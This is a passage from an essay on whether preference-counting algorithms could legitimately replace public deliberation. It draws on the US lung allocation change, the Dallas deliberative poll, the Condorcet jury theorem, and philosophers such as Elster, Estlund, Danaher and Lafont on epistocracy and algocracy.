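| Youth | 20 | 18.89 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |
| Past donation | 5 | 4.72 |

The board also replaced the formula that turns distance into points, and this matters more than the weights do. The weights alone make the change look small, since a type O candidate, for example, loses only 0.28 points for her blood type. Under OPTN's old and new distance formulas, candidates lose the following points compared with a candidate at the donor's own hospital.

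| Distance in nautical miles | Points lost, old rule | Points lost, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 700 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 11.3 |

Raising the weight to 15% while keeping the old formulas would have increased the loss at 1,000 nautical miles from 2.8 points to 4.2, but the new formula increases it to 11.25. Under the 2023 rules, Omar would outrank Paula if he could expect to live 155 days or fewer without a transplant, whereas the new rules lower that threshold to 57 days or fewer.

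### The objections

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to HRSA and OPTN in February with the support of 17 other organisations. It argued that the change would increase deaths on the waiting list, particularly among people who are hardest to match, and that skipping had "largely resolved itself". It also complained that the board had overridden its own experts without first asking patients.

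The committee's simulations only weakly support the warning about deaths, since the increase was small and may have been due to chance. The worry about hard-to-match candidates is better founded. A short woman with type O blood may find no suitable donor near her hospital for months, so she depends more on distant donors, whose lungs are much harder to get under the new formula. The simulations did show slightly fewer transplants for the shortest candidates.

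The new rule took effect in May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote. The committee members who opposed it had asked for another three to six months of monitoring. Public comment opened on 20 May, after the rule took effect, and closed on 3 July.

Most comments posted near the deadline on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* followed the same template, which asked the board to reverse its vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation had provided an automated letter and counted nearly 350 submissions through its site before the comment period closed. The total is therefore better evidence of how well the foundation organised than of what patients in general think. Some people added their own experience, including one woman who described waiting four and a half months for a heart and lungs, unable to breathe even on high-dose oxygen.

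A caregiver in Colorado wrote that medical need should always come before efficiency. Her principle is a constraint that no positive weight on distance can satisfy, including the old 10%. Under it, the board could use distance only to break ties between equally needy candidates. If the board rejected the principle, it should explain why to her, which it wouldn't do by just changing the weight.

The New York consortium supported the composite score but said that the board had shown no data proving that the old weights caused the skipping, and it asked for an analysis of how the change would affect different regions. Penn's lung transplant programme also judged the evidence insufficient in its comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026). OPTN says the change won't end out-of-sequence placements altogether.

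The 196 volunteers in 2020 and the commenters in 2026 could only advise on the weights. Officials chose them and later changed them, so the case shows measurement informing officials. It is weaker evidence about public debate, because most Americans have probably never heard of the score, and those who argued about it were mainly specialists, officials and patients' groups.

### Judging the change

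OPTN plans to give the committee monthly figures on the new rule and a detailed report every three months, covering deaths, transplants and skipped candidates, broken down by blood type, height, age, region and other characteristics. At a board meeting in June 2026, a member asked for public data on out-of-sequence placements for each organ, so that people could judge the effect on lungs. HRSA's head of data replied that the agency was still building that feature, according to minutes from OPTN (2026). Another member had noticed that no new public comments had appeared since 22 May, because a fault on the website had been hiding them.

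Skipping fell during the autumn of 2025, before the new rule existed, so a comparison with 2024 would credit the rule with that earlier fall. OPTN's evaluation plan therefore treats August 2025 to early May 2026 as a separate period of "increased AOOS [allocation out of sequence] awareness". Few very short or highly sensitised candidates will die in any three months, and the emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The board may therefore have to decide before anyone can tell whether deaths among these candidates have risen.

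## What public moral debate adds to a count of preferences

A system that counts preferences could record the Colorado caregiver's comment on the new lung score as one vote against it. In a debate, somebody could ask whether she would still put medical need first if more lungs became unusable in transit, and either of them might reconsider. Defenders of public debate believe that such exchanges lead to better decisions than counting what people thought beforehand. Researchers have tested a few of their claims about how people behave.

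### Preferences before and after an argument

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, compares voting with shopping. A shopper's choice of jacket affects hardly anyone else, so nobody can demand that she justify it. A voter chooses for other people too, and they can object if her preference comes from spite or from having given up hope of anything better. Elster thinks that adding up preferences could stop neighbours from dumping rubbish in each other's yards, but that the method is a poor way to create justice. Adding up preferences also can't stop them from leaving the rubbish to future generations, who have no preferences to count yet.

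He reconstructs the case for debate, which he attributes to Habermas, roughly as follows.

1. In a public debate, nobody can support a policy simply because it benefits her, so everyone has to appeal to the common good.
2. People who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.
3. Preferences are therefore less selfish after a debate than before it, and a better basis for a decision.

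Elster is sympathetic to the conclusion but finds weaknesses in the argument. He argues that most groups can find a theory on which the policy that benefits them is also the only one that benefits everybody. His example is the economics behind the early Reagan administration. He thinks its supporters were sincere but may have been guilty of wishful thinking. West-siders could likewise convince themselves that night buses will raise wages across the city.

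He also asks why talking about the common good should make anyone care about it. If people change what they want only to avoid feeling like hypocrites, their new preferences are no more their own than those of the fox who decided the grapes were sour. People have to be persuaded by the arguments themselves. Cohen (1989) suggests in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* that this could happen when someone finds she can't give other people any persuasive reason for her proposal and so stops wanting it.

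Public debate can do harm when it persuades only some of the participants. Suppose two districts each demand $6 million from a $10 million budget, and without a debate they would split it evenly. After a debate, one district lowers its demand to $4 million out of fairness but the other doesn't, so the first gets $4 million and the second gets $6 million. For this kind of reason, Elster warns that a little discussion can be worse than none.

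Debates also run out of time, so somebody usually has to count votes at the end. Elster concludes that changing people's preferences can supplement aggregation but never replace it, and Cohen accepts that even an ideal debate may end in a vote.

### Four days in Dallas

In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

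Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved significantly closer together on 20 of these. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% before the discussions to 34% afterwards. Democrats moved in the same direction but by less, with opposition to the proposal rising from 58% to 75%. Republican support for protecting people who had entered the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's views hardly changed.

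Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. Sending every resident a balanced leaflet before measuring preferences therefore might not have the same effect as discussion.

The experiment can't show that the new opinions were better, because there is no agreed answer about refugees to compare them with. Participants did learn relevant facts, and they gave their final ratings confidentially, which reduces the pressure to conform. At a minimum, their answers depended heavily on whether they had argued about the question first.

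The changes mostly faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored the participants' answers to the 26 divisive proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
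| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

After the discussion, participants moved left on four issues and right on the economy. Ten months later, the remaining differences largely disappeared when the researchers compared them with changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs only the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh, and that participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign. That reply is fair for a single decision, but a system that measured residents' preferences every month would drift back towards its old answer as they forgot the discussion.

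The change in voting seemed to last longer. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. But even before the event, participants were better educated than the control group and about 0.33 points more liberal on the ten-point scale, which is more than the average shift of 0.27 points during the weekend. A statistical model that accounted for people's starting views still predicted too few Biden votes among moderate participants, so the initial difference probably explains only part of the gap.

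People could go on debating for these civic benefits while a system made the decisions. Elster thinks this would fail because people who know that a debate will decide nothing won't put in the effort that makes it educational. The Chartists, who campaigned for voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their campaign because they seriously hoped to win. The results from Dallas count somewhat against Elster's view, since that weekend decided nothing. But presidential candidates were arguing over the same proposals and journalists were watching, so participants may well have thought that their opinions mattered.

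### Reasons for the people who lose

Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls make different versions of another argument for debate, one that would hold even if nobody changed their mind.

1. Governments force collective decisions on people who disagree with them.
2. A government owes those people reasons that they could accept as its equals.
3. It can find out which reasons they could accept only by offering them in public and listening to the replies.
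4. A government that merely counts preferences therefore fails to give people what it owes them.

Rawls and Habermas disagree about whether people must actually reply to each other. A judge could try to apply Rawls's test alone by asking what reasonable citizens could accept. Habermas thought that people had to argue with each other, because nobody can reliably imagine everyone else's position. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes Cohen's definition of deliberative democracy, which also requires "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

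The essay *What Deliberative Democracy Means* uses the Iraq war as a hard case because presidents and prime ministers largely control decisions to go to war. George W. Bush's administration still felt it had to justify the invasion to Americans and the rest of the world. Its reasons didn't have to be good, and its central claim, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was false. But because officials had made the claim in public, people could hold it against them when inspectors found no stockpiles. A poll showing majority support for the war would have contained no claim for inspectors to disprove.

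A defender of counting can answer that there is a reason to count, which is that counting treats everyone equally. The east-siders could accept that as a general reason for counting, but it doesn't answer their complaint that the city promised them a clinic. Somebody still has to explain why 90,000 people who would rather have buses can release the city from its promise.

A stronger objection is that some disputes may have no answer that both sides could accept. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, draws on Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality permanently conflict. She thinks democracy works by letting the losers keep their standing and try again, and she criticizes the Habermas Machine for treating disagreement as a failure. If she is right, debate can't always produce the reasons that Rawls and Habermas wanted, but the winners can still learn from it what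 they are asking the losers to give up.

### A wrong without a name

Systems that measure preferences record what their designers ask about, and designers ask about what they already recognise. People sometimes recognise a new kind of wrong only after comparing experiences and arguing about what to call it. If so, a system without debate will keep missing some wrongs, however accurately it measures everything else.

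In 1974, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept touching her against her will. As Susan Brownmiller recounts in *In Our Time* (1999), an official handling Wood's claim for unemployment benefits asked why she had left. Wood had no term for what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and the state refused her claim. The following year, she and other women in the area found that nearly all of them had similar stories. They planned a public meeting and chose the name "sexual harassment" for its subject.

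Measurement came afterwards, in a 1980 federal survey in which 42% of women working for the US government said they had been sexually harassed in the previous two years. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that sexual harassment could be illegal discrimination.

Software with access to enough records might have found the pattern earlier, for example by detecting that women were leaving certain departments unusually often. But Wood's record listed "personal reasons", and many people at the time would have agreed that a supervisor's advances were a private matter. Better data could have shown how common such advances were, but not whether they were an injustice. The women also organised, and others later sued, so debate was only one cause of the change, but it supplied the category that surveys and courts later used.

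### What a majority opinion is evidence of

Perhaps a system could avoid these problems by asking people for their moral judgements and following the majority. How to interpret the result depends on what moral claims are, a question in *metaethics*.

Many philosophers think that moral claims are true or false whatever anybody believes. A majority can then be wrong, and a count is at best evidence. Condorcet showed in 1785 that it can be very good evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Three voters give a correct majority if all of them are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

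*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 55%, this comes to 57.5%. Adding voters raises the figure further, but would lower it if voters were more often wrong than right.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To use the Condorcet jury theorem, a city would need to know whether its residents are more likely to be right than wrong about the moral question, and it can't check that without already knowing the answer.

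Ireland's votes on abortion suggest that the assumptions often fail. In 1983 about 67% of voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting the unborn. In 2018, after a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people had recommended change, about 66% voted to remove it. More than a million people voted each time. If both votes asked the same moral question, and that question has an answer that doesn't depend on opinion, then a two-thirds majority was wrong at least once. That would be practically impossible if voters were independent and each was right 55% of the time. (Some people in 2018 may have opposed abortion but thought that a constitution was the wrong place to ban it, so the two questions weren't quite the same.)

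Voters are rarely independent. Suppose 101 people read the same newspaper, which is right 80% of the time. Each reader has a 60% chance of being right when the newspaper is right and a 35% chance when it is wrong. Each reader is still right 55% of the time, but the majority is right only about 78% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if the readers judged independently. Adding more readers can't raise that figure above 80%, because when the newspaper is wrong it misleads most of them.

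Debate can make each person more likely to be right, for example by exposing a false belief about what the city promised, but it can also lead everyone to the same wrong conclusion. If a debate led all 101 voters to the same conclusion, that conclusion would have to be right more than 84% of the time to do better than the independent vote. Elster similarly says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, since unanimity might come from conformity. Debate also lets people examine the arguments one by one and reject those that rest on a false fact or a contradiction, which they can't do with a count of preferences.

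Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts for a majority to get wrong. In their view, "breaking the promise is wrong" expresses disapproval, much as booing does, or reports that the speaker disapproves. This view makes counting look more attractive, because once attitudes had been counted accurately, there would seem to be nothing else to discover.

Even if the city finds that 90% of residents don't mind breaking the promise, it doesn't follow that the other 10% must give way. "The minority ought to accept what the majority feels" is another moral claim, so on this theory it too only expresses or reports an attitude, and the east-siders may not share it. The city could also count attitudes to majority rule, but it would face the same problem with anyone who rejected the result.

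The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that moral claims express attitudes, but he also holds that someone can consistently say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. That person is expressing an attitude towards cruelty that doesn't depend on how many people share it. If "wrong" simply meant "most people here disapprove", counting preferences would settle moral questions, but every reformer who said that the majority was wrong would have been contradicting herself, which is hard to believe.

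Another group of theories, including Habermas's, holds that a moral rule is valid if the people it affects would agree to it after reasoning together under fair conditions. On this view, even an accurate count of unreasoned answers measures the wrong thing. The ratings people in Dallas gave at the end of the weekend would be closer to the right thing than their ratings at the start, though perhaps not by much. Elster warns that meeting a few more of the conditions for an ideal debate doesn't guarantee a result closer to the ideal one. An AI twin that could predict a person's considered view would at least be an attempt to measure the right thing.

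### The people who do the talking

The app in the invented city gives the cleaner's score the same weight as the accountant's, but a hearing can't guarantee them equal influence. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited research showing that on American juries, men and people of higher status tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreperson. She doubted that citizens could deliberate as equals while some found it much easier to be listened to. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that deliberation favours people who speak calmly, confidently and in general terms. A woman who angrily describes her walk home at three in the morning may seem less reasonable than a man presenting a spreadsheet, even if she knows more about the streets. Young wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count as contributions alongside formal argument.

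Cohen accepts part of the criticism. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes him admitting that his ideal procedure, like Habermas's, assumes away inequalities of power. Elster fears that demanding too much participation could produce a self-appointed elite who spend their time on politics because they want power.

Moderators can reduce these inequalities by inviting quiet people to speak, as they do in Deliberative Polls. A designer of a measuring system can fairly reply that arithmetic gives everyone equal weight with less effort and without lapses. But equal weight on a question doesn't give people a chance to change it, and the cleaner can suggest street lamps only at the hearing.

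Debate can also push people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" predicts that people who already lean one way will usually lean further after talking to each other, because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and adjust their opinions to fit in. In 2005, he and two colleagues tested this in Colorado with small groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, who discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups became more extreme, and their members' views became more alike, even when they answered anonymously.

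Participants in Dallas met in mixed groups with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers, and took no public vote. The parties mostly moved closer together. The two results are compatible, but ordinary political conversation, at home or online, is often more like the Colorado discussions than the Dallas ones. This is a problem for defenders of debate, because their best evidence comes from carefully designed events, while an algorithm would mostly replace council hearings, newspaper columns and arguments between neighbours.

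Few people attend such an event. The Dallas poll included 526 of more than 150 million registered voters, and citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that making a process more deliberative won't necessarily make it more democratic, and that in the worst case a society might have to choose between deliberation and democracy. Despite its faults, the city's app would reach all 100,000 adults.

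### AI as an assistant to debate

In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could help far more people take part in debate without making decisions for them. Software could translate between participants, summarise thousands of comments, suggest more civil wording and stop a few loud people from dominating. They report an experiment in which a language model asked people to explain the arguments for their own views but offered no arguments itself. Participants' views became less extreme, apparently because they considered other perspectives more and not because their arguments improved.

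The researchers accept that most of this evidence comes from carefully designed settings. They also cite studies in which AI summaries under-represented minority opinions and flattering chatbots made people more extreme. Skewed summaries would be particularly serious in a debate among 100,000 people, because hardly anyone could check them against the original comments.

Enríquez and colleagues' case for debate is a little too optimistic. They cite the Dallas follow-up as evidence that deliberation lastingly reduces hostility between parties, but in that follow-up Fishkin and colleagues found that participants' feelings about the other party, like their policy opinions, had largely returned to where they started.

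Enríquez and colleagues want AI to find agreement among positions that people have stated, and worry about systems that write the agreement for them. This distinction is hard to maintain, since any summary contains wording that nobody used. A clearer test is who acts on the summary. In Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its policies and collected more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. According to Wichers, the suggestions helped the party find a sizeable minority who doubted the tax cuts that other parties were promising. The party chose to speak for them and won 11 seats. Its politicians had to defend that choice in public, and voters could reject it. But the chatbot's code blocked certain terms, which limited the subjects it would discuss, and Wichers could not establish whether the party knew.

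### Publics with something to win

Some political scientists think that most people form their opinions in families, churches, unions and parties, and enter politics because they want something. In their view, deliberative theory misdescribes political participation by treating people as individuals who put their interests aside and reason together for a weekend. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1927 that a public forms when the people affected by a problem recognise it and organise to deal with it. The women who named sexual harassment were a public in this sense, and they had a personal stake in the problem.

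The Minnesota organisation ISAIAH brings together churches, 46 Islamic centres and community groups, hundreds of child-care centres and a network of Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim and barbershop members, and some rural ones, supported the ruling. Doran Schrantz, its director at the time, says the groups' leaders held the coalition together because they had met regularly for years and learned to bargain over their differences. In 2023 the organisation helped win a large expansion of the state's social programmes, although its members still disagreed about abortion.

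A poll of the members in 2022 would have found a split, and a weekend of deliberation might or might not have narrowed it. Neither would have captured the members' willingness to put up with each other for the sake of later victories. Schrantz has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Strong associations also aren't always good for democracy, and civic groups in Weimar Germany, for example, helped the Nazis to organise.

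If this account is even partly right, though, a system that decides alone would give people less reason to join the parties, unions and coalitions that shape many of the preferences it measures. People join these groups largely to influence decisions, and the system would now be making them. Those who stayed would have a strong reason to campaign over the system's weights instead.

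## Whether an accurate system would have the right to decide

Suppose the invented city's system records every resident's preferences and needs exactly, correctly forecasts what the clinic and the buses would do, and makes no arithmetic errors. If it picks the buses, an east-sider could accept every figure and still ask what gives the system the right to decide.

### The case for delegation

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people. This includes voters, because their votes help to bind everyone else. In his view, good results justify a way of governing, so democracy deserves support only where it produces better results than the alternatives. By this reasoning, an accurate system would have the right to decide if it produced better results than democracy.

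1. Whoever would produce the best outcomes has the strongest claim to decide.
2. The system would produce better outcomes than the council.
3. The system therefore has a stronger claim to decide than the council.

Lechterman points out that if AI could overcome its biases and its vulnerability to hackers, people who value democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to AI as a moral obligation.

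In *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. Jurors who convict a man without listening to the evidence wrong him, even if the court selected them properly, and Brennan thinks ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens in the same way. He argues that incompetent people have no right to rule, but he doesn't claim that experts have one. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat but may not force him to follow her diet. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, Brennan considers rule by the well informed at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

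This argument works against a council that ignores the evidence, but it is much weaker against one that studies the figures and picks the second-best use of $10 million, because that council has behaved nothing like those jurors.

Step 2 also requires more than accuracy, because the highest-scoring option is the best outcome only if the objective is right. But suppose that it is.

### "What makes you boss?"

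David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But he rejects step 1. He calls the move from "I know best" to "I should rule" the *expert/boss fallacy*. *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with Caplan, tests the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If it were true, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone as long as Catholicism was correct. Estlund finds this implausible, and thinks that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument. The same objection applies to the claim that an accurate algorithm should rule.

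Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, rather than from expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so he looks for another basis for its authority. He requires a justification that people could accept from every "qualified" point of view. An atheist's view qualifies, unlike a racial supremacist's, so a government can't justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

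The east-sider's point of view surely qualifies. We are assuming the system is accurate, but she has only the engineers' word for it. If its forecasts had come within 2% of the truth for ten years, she would be unreasonable to keep doubting them. The system's objective can't build such a record, because nobody can compare it with an agreed answer about what the city owes her.

Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* adds another reason for doubt. John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps a population govern itself well, but he argues that educated people might also share a prejudice that outweighs this advantage, perhaps one that nobody has thought to look for. Similarly, engineers who test a system for bias by race, sex and income can't rule out a bias connected with something they never recorded.

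Accuracy still matters to Estlund. Tossing a coin treats everybody equally and costs less than an election, but it couldn't give laws the same authority. He thinks democratic decisions bind people because democracy does better than chance, in a way that all qualified points of view can accept. Some other arrangement might do better still but not be acceptable to all of them.

Mulligan objects that this test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. Reasonable people do disagree about whether majorities decide well. Estlund could answer that equal votes at least don't require anyone to agree that some citizens are wiser than others. But a system that gives every resident's score a weight of 1 doesn't require that either, only that residents accept that software decides better than all of them.

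### Danaher's argument, premise by premise

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher extends Estlund's worry to software. He begins with the reasoning that leads to *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best.

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by these outcomes.
2. In any society, some group knows better than the rest which outcomes these are.
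3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when that group has most or all of the authority.
4. Authority therefore belongs with an elite of knowers.

Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, notes that the group need not be permanent or generally wise. A society might favour it for only one kind of decision, and could favour software for the same reason. Danaher then gives his own argument against doing so.

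5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
7. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

He supports premise 5 by arguing that both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could justifiably treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that reliably ended in disaster would also be acceptable if only procedures mattered. He also thinks people need to understand more than a system's general purpose. A taxpayer who knows only that software looks for likely tax evaders can't dispute the factors that made it pick her.

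To support premise 6, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each new item to any shelf with room. The method saves space, but workers can find the items only by following the software's directions. He expects public decisions to depend on software in the same way because companies and governments keep their code secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program depends on many older ones.

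Premise 6 applies to some systems more than others. Anyone with a calculator can check the city's app, and the formulas for the American lung score are public. Simple systems like these can meet the demand for understanding. But if the app decides alone, residents still have no part in the decision, so a clear formula removes only half of Danaher's objection.

He considers two ways out. One is *resistance*, or refusing to use such systems. He doubts this is practical when data-collecting devices are everywhere and often go unnoticed. He also thinks it would sacrifice benefits such as catching tax evaders and running electricity grids on renewable power. Software might be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although programmers can build the same prejudices into it.

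The other is *accommodation*, which means keeping the systems while helping people to understand and take part in them. Danaher examines four proposals.

| Proposal | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|
| A right to human review, which EU law has included in some form since 1995 | Nobody can follow some systems, and only experts can follow the others, so experts would end up ruling |
| Drugs or implants that improve reasoning | They might bring everyone up to the level of the cleverest people, but the software may be beyond them too |
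| Citizens who record and monitor the authorities | Recordings don't explain how software reached a decision |
| Personal AI assistants, or merging human minds with software | People would depend on whoever made the assistants, and merging is speculative and might leave no separate individuals to take part |

Danaher illustrates the problem with assistants with the example of humans and computers playing chess as teams. The best human players could be poor partners because they overruled the computer too often. Assistants might likewise train people to defer. He favours a combination of review and enhancement but isn't confident that the technology will arrive in time.

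The proposal to use assistants has changed the most since 2016. A resident can now ask a language model to explain a scoring formula in ordinary words. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* considers having people ask the model to trace a collective decision back to what individuals said, and calls this form of accountability "highly precarious". A fluent explanation may not describe what the system did.

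### Whether an algorithm owes anyone reasons

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) questions the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, not because it is wrong in itself. For instance, a mayor who hides her reasons for closing a school may wrong parents by withholding an explanation she owes them. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, at least not in the same sense. Volkov concludes that standards for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

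One reply is that the duties belong to whoever uses the algorithm. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. On this view, the council owes the east-sider an explanation before it installs the system and for as long as the system runs. It can't escape the duty by delegating the work, just as the mayor couldn't escape hers by leaving the decision to a consultant.

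The reply is less convincing when the system sets its own objective and nobody can switch it off. Jorgensen, commenting on the philosopher Seth Lazar's work, suggests starting with the rights of the people subject to power instead of with the ruler. That helps, but a right to reasons is usually a right against somebody who owes them. A landslide that destroys a house violates nobody's rights, although the owner may have a complaint against officials who could have prevented it.

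Volkov's point is also a problem for the system's supporters. If an algorithm is too unlike a person to owe anyone reasons, it is probably too unlike a person to have a right to anyone's obedience. Residents might still have good reason to follow its advice, as they do with a weather forecast. But if the city forces them to comply, the city itself needs the authority to do so.

### Standing as equals

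Other philosophers think that who rules matters even if the decisions are perfect. Niko Kolodny's "subordination complaint", as summarised in an abstract published by ECPR (2023), is that people subject to political rule become the social inferiors of other individuals, although they have a claim to stand as their equals. His solution is to give everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so that no individual ranks above another.

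Estlund, whom Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, makes the related point that a majority rules the minority on one decision, whereas under expert rule some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". Landa and Pevnick object that even if this defends direct democracy, it doesn't automatically defend representative democracy. The distinction may also give little comfort to east-siders who lose every vote by nine to one.

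Software may avoid the subordination complaint. Lechterman observes that his imaginary algocrat wouldn't live among its subjects or demand privileges from them, so obeying it need not make anyone another person's inferior. It could even remove some existing inequality. If a formula decided who got a permit, residents would no longer have a reason to flatter the clerk whose goodwill they now depend on.

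This escape works only if nobody controls the formula. If an official can change an east-side score's weight from 1 to 3, residents are subject to that official. If the system sets the weight itself, no person outranks them, but they are all equally powerless. Lechterman also mentions the argument that people in this position would feel alienated from a society they had no part in making. He admits that nobody knows how much this matters, and that many people might accept the loss in return for much less injustice.

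Thomas Christiano's version is harder to answer. He argues that people disagree about justice and tend to see it from their own position, so a society must treat them as equals in a way they can all see. He thinks giving each person an equal say achieves this. An accurate system might treat everyone equally without anyone being able to tell. The app could publish its calculations, but someone would still have to decide whether equal treatment means adding up raw scores or rescaling them first. On Christiano's view, people should settle that question together as equals.

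### Blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Cristina Lafont criticizes theories that expect citizens to defer blindly to majorities, experts or small groups of randomly selected citizens. Deference is blind when citizens have to obey whatever the deciders choose. In her view, people govern themselves only if nobody forces them to obey laws that they can't endorse, on reflection, as at least reasonable. They can defer to others and still govern themselves, provided that they can examine and challenge the decisions.

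Her argument against the last group applies directly to AI twins. Suppose 99 citizens change their minds after a weekend of discussion, while the rest of the public still holds the old view and hasn't heard the arguments. If the new view becomes law at once, the rest have to obey a decision that others made for them. If a city replaced the weekend with a prediction, it would be making the west-sider obey a view because her twin had come to hold it.

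An Australian case shows the harm that blind deference to software can do. From 2016, a government scheme later known as Robodebt compared people's welfare payments with their yearly income from tax records, which it spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her income at $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. She would then have to prove she owed nothing. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts.

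Even an accurate system needs to let residents challenge its decisions, because they could not otherwise tell it apart from an inaccurate one like Robodebt. People who received Robodebt letters couldn't tell from them whether the calculation was right. They found the mistake by comparing the calculation with their own payslips and challenging it, and later by going to court.

### Courts, juries and central banks

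Democracies already let some bodies decide without a popular vote. In a talk summarised in a handout, Lazar suggests testing such power by asking whether the right people hold it and whether they use it properly. He calls the first test "authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for the second. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, passes only the second test. The following bodies have a better claim to pass both.

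| Body | Who sets its aim | Reasons it gives | Removal and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court | The constitution | Written judgments, including dissents | Judges serve a single term of up to 12 years, and parliament can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds majorities |
| The Bank of England's interest-rate committee | Parliament, with an inflation target that the government confirms each year | Published votes and minutes, and an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point | Members serve fixed terms, and the Treasury can temporarily give orders in an economic emergency |
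| An English or American criminal jury | The law that defines the crime | Usually none | It disbands after the trial, and a higher court can overturn a conviction |

Estlund uses the jury as his model of authority without perfect accuracy. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him because trials use evidence and cross-examination to find the truth, even though they sometimes fail.

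The city could give its system many of the same features. The council could set the aim by law, publish the weights and scores, and let the mandate lapse unless councillors vote to renew it. So the lack of a popular vote on each decision can't by itself make the system illegitimate, unless these bodies are illegitimate too.

But the comparison has limits. A defendant's lawyer can persuade the jurors, whereas the east-sider can't persuade a system that adds up scores. The German court has to explain why one principle outweighs another. The system's published scores would show how it chose the buses but not why an east-side score should have a weight of 1.

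Central banks are a precedent only for delegating narrower jobs. Most people want stable prices, and specialists can judge from later figures how well a bank has done. Even so, higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers, and critics complain that unelected officials make such choices. Dividing a city's budget consists mostly of choices that help some people and hurt others.

### Voting to hand over power

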